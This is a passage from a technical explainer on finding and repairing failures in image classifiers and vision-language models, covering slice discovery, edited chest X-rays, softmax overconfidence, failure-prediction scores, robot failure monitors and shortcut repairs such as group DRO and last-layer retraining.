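where Ω(r) is the set of waves (u, v) at level *r*. The list of averages is the picture's profile. The distance between two X-rays is 1 minus the correlation between their profiles, so only the shape of a profile counts. The profiles (8, 4, 2) and (16, 8, 4) have a distance of 0, although one image has twice the contrast. The profiles (8, 4, 2) and (8, 2, 4) have a distance of 0.21, because the second picture has relatively more fine detail.

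The researchers trained networks on Stanford X-rays and tested them on images from Stanford and three other sources. For fluid around the lungs in the NIH images, the AUROC was between 0.824 and 0.863 in every group defined by age, sex or the direction of the X-ray, but 0.645 in the worst frequency group. The researchers picked this group after measuring all of them, so part of the gap may be due to chance. But in a separate experiment, the AUROC varied more between frequency groups than between random groups with the same sizes and label mix, in some cases nearly twice as much.

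The researchers could not readily explain the differences by anything visible in the images or the patients' characteristics, so an engineer who finds such a group has no description to check and no obvious data to collect. But a hospital can calculate a new X-ray's profile without knowing the diagnosis, so it could treat answers on images from a weak group with more caution.

An unusual profile alone is a less reliable warning. For three findings at three new sources, the researchers pooled the images that did not fit any sizeable group and compared their AUROC with that of the whole test set. The pooled images had a lower AUROC in seven of the nine comparisons, by up to 0.209, and a higher one in the other two.

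### Editing one thing at a time

Groups of real images usually differ in several ways at once. For example, the patients with chest drains were also the ones doctors had already treated. Editing an image can in principle isolate one difference, as in DeGrave and colleagues' experiment with X-ray markers. Some engineers generate whole scenes by computer for the same reason.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) automates such edits for chest X-rays. It combines a model that generates X-rays from text with a general image-editing method. The system adds some random noise to a real X-ray, then removes the noise step by step, guided by a prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". The result should show the same patient with a new disease.

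The researchers applied eight such requests to each of 100 X-rays with no recorded disease, and a radiologist and a radiology resident read the resulting images without knowing what had been requested. The two readers judged 745 of the 800 images realistic. For six diseases, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images. The rates were only 76% for emphysema and 70% for small nodules, so the researchers left these two out of later tests. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, which may have made the images seem more convincing than they were.

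RoentMod often changed more than the researchers asked for. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs, which is medically plausible because heart disease often causes such fluid. It also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images meant to show each of the other diseases.

Cooke and colleagues then tested four published X-ray models. They ran each model on the original and edited images, and expressed each output as a percentile of the model's outputs on the whole collection. For example, if adding a lung mass moves the output for "hernia" from the 30th to the 70th percentile, it has risen 40 points. In all four models, adding one disease changed the outputs for the others. In ElixrB, a model from Google, the outputs for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points. In Ark+, the least affected model, the outputs for every other finding rose by 20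 to 58 points when RoentMod added a mass.

The researchers interpret this as shortcut learning, in which any sign of illness makes a model expect other illnesses. That is plausible, because sick patients often have several findings at once. But some of the rise may be correct, since many edited images also showed an enlarged heart. The test also compares an original image with one redrawn by a generator, so a model may be responding to traces of the redrawing. Both ElixrB and Ark+ tended to report fluid in the lungs whatever disease RoentMod had added, which could result from either shortcut learning or traces of the redrawing. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may contain changes too subtle for human readers to see. Testing the models on edited images with no disease added would help separate these causes.

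The researchers also trained a new model on 65,315 real NIH X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones. Its AUROC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a published model trained only on NIH images, both on new NIH images and on X-rays from the Boston hospital that had supplied the generator's training data. On images from other hospitals, it was 1% to 11% higher for five of six diseases. Models trained on much larger collections of real images still did better on these hospitals' X-rays.

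After the model was retrained on images edited by RoentMod, adding one disease to an image raised its outputs for other diseases much less. But the retrained model tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present, because each training edit had added only one disease. Retraining on artificial images can replace one misleading pattern with another.

### Training a model to ask hard questions

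Vision-language models answer open questions, so there is no fixed list of classes on which to count errors. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained one model to write questions that another gets wrong. The method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to increase a numerical reward. The questioner writes questions about a photograph, the model under test answers them, and a larger model checks whether each question is valid and each answer correct. The reward is

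reward = a × (novelty of meaning + novelty of wording) × V × (1 − C) − b × (1 − V)

where *V* is 1 for a valid question, *C* is 1 for a correct answer, and *a* and *b* are constants. Novelty of meaning is 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest earlier question about that photograph that the tested model got wrong. Novelty of wording is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of recorded questions with the same first two words.

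Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, and the tested model gives a wrong answer to a valid question with a similarity of 0.6 to an earlier one. If nine recorded questions also began with "How many", the reward is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If none had, it would be 1.4. The reward for an invalid question is −1.

The researchers used 1,000 everyday photographs and models with 3 billion to 8 billion weights, much smaller than the best commercial ones. The smallest model wrongly answered 47.6% of the trained questioner's valid questions, compared with 39.9% for the best competing method and 32.2% for an untrained questioner. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged these answers, and human judges agreed with it on 75% of a sample.

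Without the novelty terms, the rate of wrong answers rose to 66.7%, but the questioner used only a few templates, such as questions that start with "How many", and so kept exposing the same weakness.

A larger questioner found more failures, and the newest model under test, Qwen3-VL, failed least often.

| Model under test | Wrong answers, questioner with 3 billion weights | Wrong answers, questioner with 7 billion weights |
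|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion weights | 47.6% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion weights | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion weights | 29.4% | 39.0% |

Some weaknesses shrank much more than others. With the smaller questioner, the error rate on questions about small differences fell from 58.2% for the smallest model to 12.2% for Qwen3-VL, while on questions about signs it fell only from 57.5% to 49.9%. A developer could use a list of such weaknesses to decide which training pictures to collect.

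The rates are a poor guide to how often users would get wrong answers, because the questioner learned to ask hard questions. Its questions also became longer and more roundabout during training. One involved finding a traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. Few drivers or doctors would phrase a question that way, so an engineer would have to check whether a weakness found by the questioner also appears with ordinary questions.

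### Failures that are missing from the data

Slice discovery cannot find a kind of failure that the labelled images do not contain. Suppose one X-ray in 1,000 shows an unusual implant and the model is wrong on half of these. A hospital with 2,000 labelled X-rays would expect two such images and one error, and no program can form a group from one error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that a list of hypotheses written by a language model may be incomplete. The problem is worse for an engineer who has no labels from a new hospital, because nobody can tell which of the model's answers there are wrong.

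Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give engineers a false sense of security, and recommend using it alongside ordinary tests on accurately labelled, representative images. Domino missed 64% of the slices in its own evaluation, where every slice was known to exist, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Generated images can fill some of the gaps, but only for conditions that someone has thought of and that the generator can produce. RoentMod works best with short requests for clearly defined diseases, and it learned what those diseases look like from X-rays from a single Boston hospital.

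## Can a system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Searches for failures before release miss some, so operators also need warnings about individual answers while a system is in use. The warning that takes the least extra computation is the confidence that a classifier already computes. Chapagai and colleagues found that adding heatmaps to confidence barely improved error detection.

### How scores become confidence

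A classifier gives a picture *x* one score fₖ(x) for each class *k*. The softmax turns the highest score into a confidence:

confidence = e^f_top(x) / Σₖ e^fₖ(x)

Suppose the scores for three classes are 8, 2 and 1. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, e² about 7.4 and e¹ about 2.7, the confidence is 2,981 / 2,991, or 99.7%. If the network doubled every score, to 16, 4 and 2, the confidence would rise to 99.9993%, even though the picture and the evidence for each class would be the same.

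Training encourages such growth because a network that already labels its training pictures correctly can lower its loss further just by scaling up all its scores. The formula also does not measure whether the picture resembles the training data, so a photograph of a chair can produce the same scores of 8, 2 and 1 as a photograph of a coyote.

A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides every score by a constant *T*. Engineers choose *T* using held-out labelled pictures so that confidence matches accuracy. With *T* = 2, the scores 8, 2 and 1 become 4, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence falls to 93%. The system's answer never changes, because the order of the scores stays the same.

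### Confidence far from the training data

Some networks can become more confident the further an input is from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks that use the ReLU rule, which sets negative sums to zero.

Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. If every pixel value is multiplied by a growing number α, the input moves along a straight line. It eventually stays in one region, because there are finitely many regions and a straight line can't leave one and re-enter it. Each score then changes at a constant rate, and the lead of the fastest-growing score over the others increases without limit.

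Suppose the leading score grows as 3α and the only other score as 2α. The confidence is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 100% as α increases for almost any starting input, unless two classes have identical weights in that last region. Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because dividing the scores by a constant only slows their growth.

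The theorem does not strictly cover real images, because their pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and so they cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%.

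A network's confidence can fall on ordinary unfamiliar photographs and still be far too high. A network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 94.9% on new pictures of those classes and 80.0% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of them. With ten classes to choose from, its confidence on the house numbers should have been near 10%.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence to noise images, including noise altered to raise the networks' confidence. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers fell to 26.3%, and its error rate on familiar pictures did not rise. Its average confidence was still 76.4% on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. The training helped least when the unfamiliar pictures looked most like the familiar ones.

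### Calibration, unfamiliar images and failure prediction

Researchers use confidence for three tasks that are easy to confuse:

- Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy. Of all answers with a confidence of 80%, about 80% should be right.
- Out-of-distribution detection means recognising an image of a kind that was absent from the training data, or very rare in it.
- Failure prediction means estimating whether a particular answer is wrong.

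A model can be well calibrated without separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and vice versa. Suppose a model reads 100 X-rays with 80% confidence in each answer and is right on 80 of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but a radiologist cannot tell from its confidence which 20 to check. If another model gives 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one, it separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated.

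Out-of-distribution detection also may not identify a classifier's errors. A detector that flags every drawing of a dog as unfamiliar works as intended even if the classifier labels all those drawings correctly, and it would miss every mistake on a familiar photograph. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, criticised research that is presented as a way to catch a classifier's errors but measures only whether a score recognises images from a different collection.

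Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Tucker, 2021) reports an example of very poor calibration, described by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force. The Air Force had trained an experimental program for recognising targets on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. In the test, another sensor viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right perhaps 25% of the time but 90% confident.

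Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, which is plausible. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which change mattered. The two percentages are rough figures that an officer gave aloud, without a count of images. If they are about right, an operator who accepted every answer would have been wrong about three times out of four.

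Models that are well calibrated on familiar images can also become poorly calibrated when noise is added. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested 14 CIFAR-10 models on pictures with four kinds of added noise. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. They also note that temperature scaling improves calibration without changing how confidence ranks the images, so it does little to help predict failures. The ranking stays exactly the same with two classes, but some images can swap places when there are more.

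### Plain confidence against elaborate scores

Researchers have proposed many scores to replace plain softmax confidence. To compare them, Jaeger and colleagues imagined a system that keeps its most reliable-looking answers and refuses the rest. They measured the error rate among the kept answers and averaged it over every possible cut-off:

AURC = (1/N) Σₖ Rₖ

where *N* is the number of answers and Rₖ is the error rate among the *k* answers with the best scores. Suppose there are four answers and one is wrong. If the wrong answer ranks third, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and their average is 0.146. If it ranks last, the average is 0.063. A lower value is better, and a more accurate classifier also gets a lower value.

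Jaeger and colleagues compared about a dozen scores on six image collections, including camera-trap pictures and the tissue slides of Camelyon17. Some scores came from extra networks trained to predict errors, and others from running a network 50 times with random parts switched off. None of the published methods beat plain softmax confidence across the whole range of failures. Methods designed for out-of-distribution detection did best on images from a completely different setting, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles, but mostly lost to softmax confidence on damaged pictures and new varieties of known classes.

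Confidence can be hard to beat and still be unreliable. On Camelyon17, the AURC for a convolutional network's confidence was 0.010 on slides from the training hospitals and 0.143 on slides from another hospital. If a system had used confidence to choose which answers to keep at the new hospital, those answers would have had an average error rate of about 14%.

A simple rounding error also affected the tests. Computers usually store confidences with 32 bits, which rounds very high values to exactly 1. For one vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the pictures, so those pictures could not be ranked by confidence. With 64 bits, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.859 to 0.949.

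Tests on medical images gave similar results. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that none of the advanced scores it tested consistently beat softmax confidence across its datasets. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) tested scores under several kinds of distribution shift on four biomedical datasets and found that none of the common scores reliably prevented confident mistakes.

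Recent attempts to improve on confidence by adding other information have mostly failed too. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured how far a picture's embedding lies from the average embedding of its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, confidence alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.923. Distance alone reached 0.822, and combining distance with two confidence measures reached 0.881, still worse than confidence alone. The study trained only one network and used only familiar kinds of pictures.

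Another intuitive idea is to change the picture slightly and see whether the answer survives. Kalita and Singh rotated, brightened, blurred and compressed pictures, changed their contrast and added noise. For one family of networks, this check had an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. The reason lies in the gap between the two highest scores. A change can flip the answer only if

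gap ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the list of score changes. For the scores 8, 2 and 1, the gap is 6, so the list must have a length of at least 4.24. The smallest change that reaches a tie lowers the top score by 3 and raises the next by 3. The answers that flip are therefore mostly those with small gaps, and confidence is already low for them.

The check was a better error signal than the score gap on noisy pictures, where confidence was most inflated. But combining the check with confidence kept a clear advantage only if the combination had been trained on labelled pictures with similar noise. When it was trained on every other type of damage and then tested on noise, the gain in AUROC was 0.002. An engineer would need labelled examples of the problem in advance, and a hospital with an unexpected new scanner doesn't have them.

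### What confidence leaves out

Despite these failures, an embedding contains some information that confidence does not reflect. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes this blind spot and a method, CANARY, that uses some of that information.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, (a, b), and the scores for two classes are *a* and −*a*. The embeddings (2, 0) and (2, 9) both give a confidence of 98%, since *b* does not affect the scores. If *b* was close to 0 in every training picture of that class, a picture with the embedding (2, 9) is very unusual, but its confidence does not reflect this.

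ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, represents an image as an embedding of 768 numbers. Confidence is a single number computed from that embedding, so for any given image, a small change to the embedding affects confidence most along one direction and hardly at all along the 767 directions perpendicular to it. These 767 directions differ from image to image, and larger changes along them can still affect confidence.

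CANARY works on a finished network, without retraining it:

1. It takes the embeddings of the training pictures that the network classified correctly and finds the 512 directions in which they vary most. It removes these directions, because they mostly separate the classes and confidence already reflects them. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 directions.
2. For a new picture, it measures the distance in the remaining directions to the 100th nearest training picture of the predicted class. A large distance means that the picture is unusual for that class.
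3. It compares the distance and the confidence with those of correctly classified validation pictures. This gives two numbers between 0 and 1, s_r for the distance and s_m for the confidence, and a low value is a warning.
4. It combines them as S = w ln(s_m) + (1 − w) ln(s_r), where the weight *w* comes from ordinary validation pictures.

A picture with typical confidence (s_m = 0.5) and a very unusual embedding (s_r = 0.01) gets a combined score of −1.87 when *w* = 0.70, the same as a picture whose two values are both 0.15. When *w* = 0.95, it scores −0.89, the same as a picture whose values are both 0.41. The unusual embedding therefore barely affects the score at *w* = 0.95, the weight CANARY selected for ViT-B/16.

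Shin and Kim tested CANARY, which combines a classifier's confidence with the embedding, on five networks. They used ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and the 75 combinations of damage type and strength in ImageNet-C, for a total of 385 conditions. CANARY matched or beat confidence alone in 379 conditions by AUROC, and in 382 by a version of AURC that subtracts the part due to the classifier's accuracy. Its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002. A similar method that also combines confidence with the embedding matched or beat confidence alone in only 289 conditions, and its AUROC was up to 0.039 lower.

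The improvements were small. The table gives the average AUROC over the 77 conditions for three of the networks.

| Network | Weight on confidence | Confidence alone | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

For EfficientNet-B4, the gain means that CANARY correctly orders about nine more of every 1,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gains were larger on some collections of real pictures. For example, the AUROC for the Swin-B network on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R rose from 0.820 to 0.839.

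The count of 382 also covers less variety than it seems to, because 375 of the 385 conditions come from the same 15 kinds of artificial damage. On CIFAR-100, a different method had a higher average AUROC than CANARY, but it did much worse than confidence on some ImageNet tests. CANARY thus adds little computation and rarely does harm. It cannot catch a mistake when an image looks typical of the wrong class, because the image's distance is then small. A hospital's tag on an X-ray might cause this kind of mistake.

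### Promises about missed failures

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to give robot operators a limit on how many failures will go undetected, which a ranking of answers does not provide. A vision-language-action model takes camera pictures and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", and produces the robot's movements.

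One monitor for robots is a small network that reads the robot model's embeddings at each step, computes a failure score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The alarm counts as a success only if it comes no later than the mistake. By that standard, Tesla's detector for poor visibility failed in the crashes NHTSA reviewed.

The researchers set the threshold using 158 to 209 recorded episodes that the monitor had not trained on. For each candidate threshold, they counted the false alarms and the failures caught in time. They then calculated how likely counts at least this good would be if the true rates violated the guaranteed limits. They accepted a threshold only if this was very unlikely, so that both guarantees hold with at least 90% probability. If no threshold passed, the method gave no guarantee.

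This guarantee assumes that new episodes resemble the recorded ones. To test what happens when they don't, Podolinsky and colleagues held out whole tasks or skills in 14 simulated runs. On new episodes of familiar tasks, both promises held in every run that received them. The table gives the results on unseen tasks, with the published percentages converted to numbers of runs.

| Promised limit on false alarms | Promised share of failures caught in time | Runs with a promise, of 14 | False-alarm limit held | Catch rate held |
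|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 | 4 | 9 |

The new method's false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of the runs that had one, and its catch rate held in 57% to 90%. At the same settings, two older ways of setting a threshold kept their false-alarm limit in at most 29% of runs, and they gave no guarantee about missed failures. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the older ones set a threshold in all 14 runs, including those in which the new method gave no guarantee.

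The guarantees were also modest, since a monitor guaranteed to catch only 35% of failures may miss the other 65%. No run could support a 10% limit on false alarms. The percentages are rough because several runs shared the same unseen tasks.

As with flags on chest X-rays, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common real cases are. If π is the share of episodes that fail, β the promised catch rate and α the limit on false alarms, the chance that an alarm is correct is at least

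πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

About 58% of the simulated episodes failed. If a system caught 35% of those failures and raised false alarms in at most 20% of successful episodes, at least 71% of its alarms would be correct. For a robot that fails in 5% of episodes, the same rates would guarantee only that 8% of alarms are correct.

### What refusing to answer costs

A system that can flag its doubtful answers still has to pass them to somebody. In Gogulapati's results on CIFAR-10, obtained under good conditions, the network got 708 of 10,000 test pictures wrong. With a threshold meant to keep the error rate below 5%, it answered 8,482 pictures and got about 174 of them (2.05%) wrong. It declined to answer the other 1,518, of which it would have got about 534 wrong and 984, roughly two out of three, right.

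Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness, rejects photographs of the retina that it rates too poor to grade. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes its use at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses there had been sending photographs to eye specialists elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The software could answer within minutes, but in the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%.

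Lighting was one cause, because only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken enough for good photographs. Nurses spent time retaking pictures and were frustrated when the software rejected one they could read themselves. Slow internet connections added delays because the clinics had to upload each picture.

Under the study's rules, patients with rejected photographs were referred to an eye specialist at another site. Some had to travel far and miss a day of work, although nobody had found any sign of disease. Some nurses, worried about causing needless hardship, discouraged patients from taking part.

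The software rejected photographs based on their quality, so the rejection rate does not show how often it would have been wrong. A strict quality rule can protect patients from bad answers but also send many on unnecessary trips. The researchers later changed the procedure so that a specialist reviewed the rejected photographs and the patient's records before deciding on a referral. This saved patients some travel but took up specialists' time, which the software was supposed to save.

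## Does finding the cause let engineers repair the model?

Engineers would rather repair a model than have specialists check its doubtful answers. Waymo could change one planning rule, but a classifier has no such rule to change. Engineers have to retrain all or part of the network, usually on different images or with a different loss function.

Much of the research on such repairs uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of ocean, lake or forest. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but in the training set 95% of the waterbirds are over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so it can use the background as a shortcut. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

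The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the usual way, and it had an average accuracy of 97.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 63.7%.

### Adding pictures from the weak group

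The most direct repair is to add pictures in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained the same kind of network on versions of the Waterbirds dataset that differed in the share of birds shown on their usual background.

| Birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy |
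|---|---|
| 100% | 38.4% |
| 95% | 73.8% |
| 50% | 91.9% |

Even a few counterexamples helped a lot. The researchers could paste any bird onto any background, but a hospital cannot produce more X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs on request. Engineers can generate artificial images instead, though retraining a model on edited X-rays replaced one misleading pattern with another.

Engineers can also show the network the rare pictures more often. When Sagawa and colleagues drew training pictures from all four groups equally often, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% and average accuracy fell to 95.1%. Discarding pictures until the groups are the same size also works. Kirichenko and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for this method. On Waterbirds it leaves only 224 pictures, which is probably enough only because the network has already trained on ImageNet.

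### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all pictures. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, lowers the loss of the worst group:

min_θ max_g E_g[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, ℓ is the loss on picture *x* with label *y*, and E_g is the average over the pictures in group *g*.

Suppose network A has a loss of 0.05 on 99% of the pictures and 2.0 on the remaining 1%, which form one group. Network B has a loss of 0.10 on every picture. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which is lower for A, at about 0.07. Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst group, which is lower for B, at 0.10 compared with 2.0 for A.

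During training, the program keeps an importance score for each group. It multiplies each score by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant and the loss is that group's, then rescales the scores to add up to 1. If η were 1, two groups with equal scores and losses of 0.1 and 1.1 would end up with scores of 0.27 and 0.73. The program then adjusts the network's weights more strongly for pictures from the group with the higher score.

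With ordinary settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on new pictures. The networks classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and the worst group's training loss was already close to zero, so group DRO had little left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop the network from fitting its training pictures perfectly, either by penalising large weights heavily or by ending training early. With the best settings, group DRO reached 91.4%.

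Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%, so the error rate more than doubled on pictures with the same mix of groups as the training set. The background is a useful clue in that mix, and a network that ignores it will make some mistakes it used to avoid. The repair is worthwhile only if the mix changes when the model is in use or if errors on the rare group are especially serious.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture, but the labels need not be exact. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, a network learning to recognise blond hair can use sex as a shortcut because few of the blond people are men. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant properties, such as eyeglasses. With these labels, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training.

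### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that most of a network may not need repair. They tested their Waterbirds networks on birds against plain grey backgrounds. The network trained on the standard dataset had a worst-group accuracy of 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even the network trained without any birds on unusual backgrounds reached 94%. The embeddings therefore contained the information needed to recognise the birds, but the last layer gave the background too much weight.

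Suppose an embedding has two numbers, *b* for the bird and *g* for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. The last layer computes *b* + 2*g* and classifies the picture as a waterbird if the result is positive. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the layer misclassifies it. A new last layer trained on a balanced set of pictures, where the background does not predict the label, might compute 2*b* + 0*g*. The same bird would then score 2, and the new layer would classify it correctly.

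The repair, called deep feature reweighting, replaces only the network's last layer. The researchers took labelled pictures that the network had not trained on, drew equal numbers from each group, and trained a new last layer on them. They repeated this ten times with different random draws and averaged the results. The table compares this repair with those from Sagawa and colleagues' study.

| Repair | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
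|---|---|---|
| Showing rare groups more often | 97.0% → 95.1% | 63.7% → 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 97.0% → 93.5% | 63.7% → 91.4% |
| Retraining the last layer | 98.1% → 94.2% | 74.9% → 92.9% |

The two teams trained their networks differently, so the starting points differ and the table cannot show which repair is best. Retraining the last layer takes the least computation. It took minutes on one graphics processor, even with ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures.

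A retrained last layer can only use what the earlier layers have learned. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on the repainted ImageNet pictures, its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Retraining the whole network on those pictures raises shape bias to 81.4%.

In a harder test, *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) planted four shortcuts, such as a coloured tint and a border, in pictures of cats and dogs, and trained a network on them from scratch. Retraining only the last layer on pictures with the shortcuts randomised gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network, because the original network had hardly learned to recognise the animals. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical images and concluded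 that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to shortcuts.

### Repairing one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but real pictures often have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. Each picture shows a city car or a country car in the centre, a city or country scene behind it, and an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time.

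Li and colleagues trained networks with group DRO, using labels for either one shortcut or both. They report how far accuracy falls when the background or the object does not match the car, and the table lists the accuracies calculated from those drops.

| Training | Usual mix | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
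| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

When only the background had labels, the network handled unusual backgrounds better and unusual objects much worse. Labelling only the object had the opposite effect. The researchers named this after the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. The repaired networks did better than the original when both the background and the object were unusual.

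Alavi explains this pattern with a simple model that adds up the clues in an image, where a positive score gives the right answer. Suppose the car itself adds 3, while the background adds 2 and the object adds 4 if they are usual for that car, and each subtracts the same amount if it is unusual. A car with its usual background and an unusual object scores 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, which is right. If engineers remove the network's reliance on the background, the score becomes 3 − 4 = −1, which is wrong, because the background had been compensating for the object. When both clues are unusual, the same change raises the score from −3 to −1, which is still wrong. In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can break groups that used to work.

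The proof covers only this simplified model, but real networks mostly behaved as predicted. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut. Removing reliance on the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on birds for which only the watermark was unusual fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing reliance on both shortcuts brought worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

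Li and colleagues also found a naturally occurring watermark shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every test picture, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, partly because the model mistook many other objects for cartons. Retraining the last layer on repainted pictures made the model rely less on texture but more on the watermark, perhaps because the characters still stand out after repainting.

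Their own remedy trains a separate last layer for each known shortcut, using pictures altered to break that shortcut. It then combines the layers' answers according to which alteration a new picture resembles. On UrbanCars, accuracy stayed within 6 percentage points of its usual level even when both clues were unusual. The method does not need each picture labeled for shortcuts, but the engineer has to know every shortcut in advance.

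### What the engineer has to know

Alavi compared repairs under the same training conditions, and the table gives the worst-group accuracy for each. "Just Train Twice" trains one network, then a second that gives more weight to the images the first got wrong.

| Repair | What the engineer supplies | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary labels | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| Just Train Twice | Shortcut labels for tuning only | 80.6% | 71.2% |
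| Group DRO | Shortcut labels for all training pictures | 86.3% | 80.5% |
| Retraining the last layer | Shortcut labels for a small set | 92.2% | 86.9% |
| Exact edits | A list of suspected shortcuts and a way to edit them | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| Generated edits | Ordinary labels | 80.0% | 72.0% |

Every method needs some information beyond the training pictures. The same pictures could come from a world where the background stays a reliable clue or from one where the bird does, and engineers cannot tell from the pictures alone which world the network will be used in.

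The study in the last row of the table tests whether a program can find the cause and repair the network without help. A vision-language model captions the pictures the network gets wrong or is unsure about, and those it gets confidently right. A language model compares the two sets of captions and lists suspected shortcuts, such as "forest background". An image editor then alters each suspected feature, and the program checks whether the network's scores change. Finally, the program retrains the network on the edited pictures.

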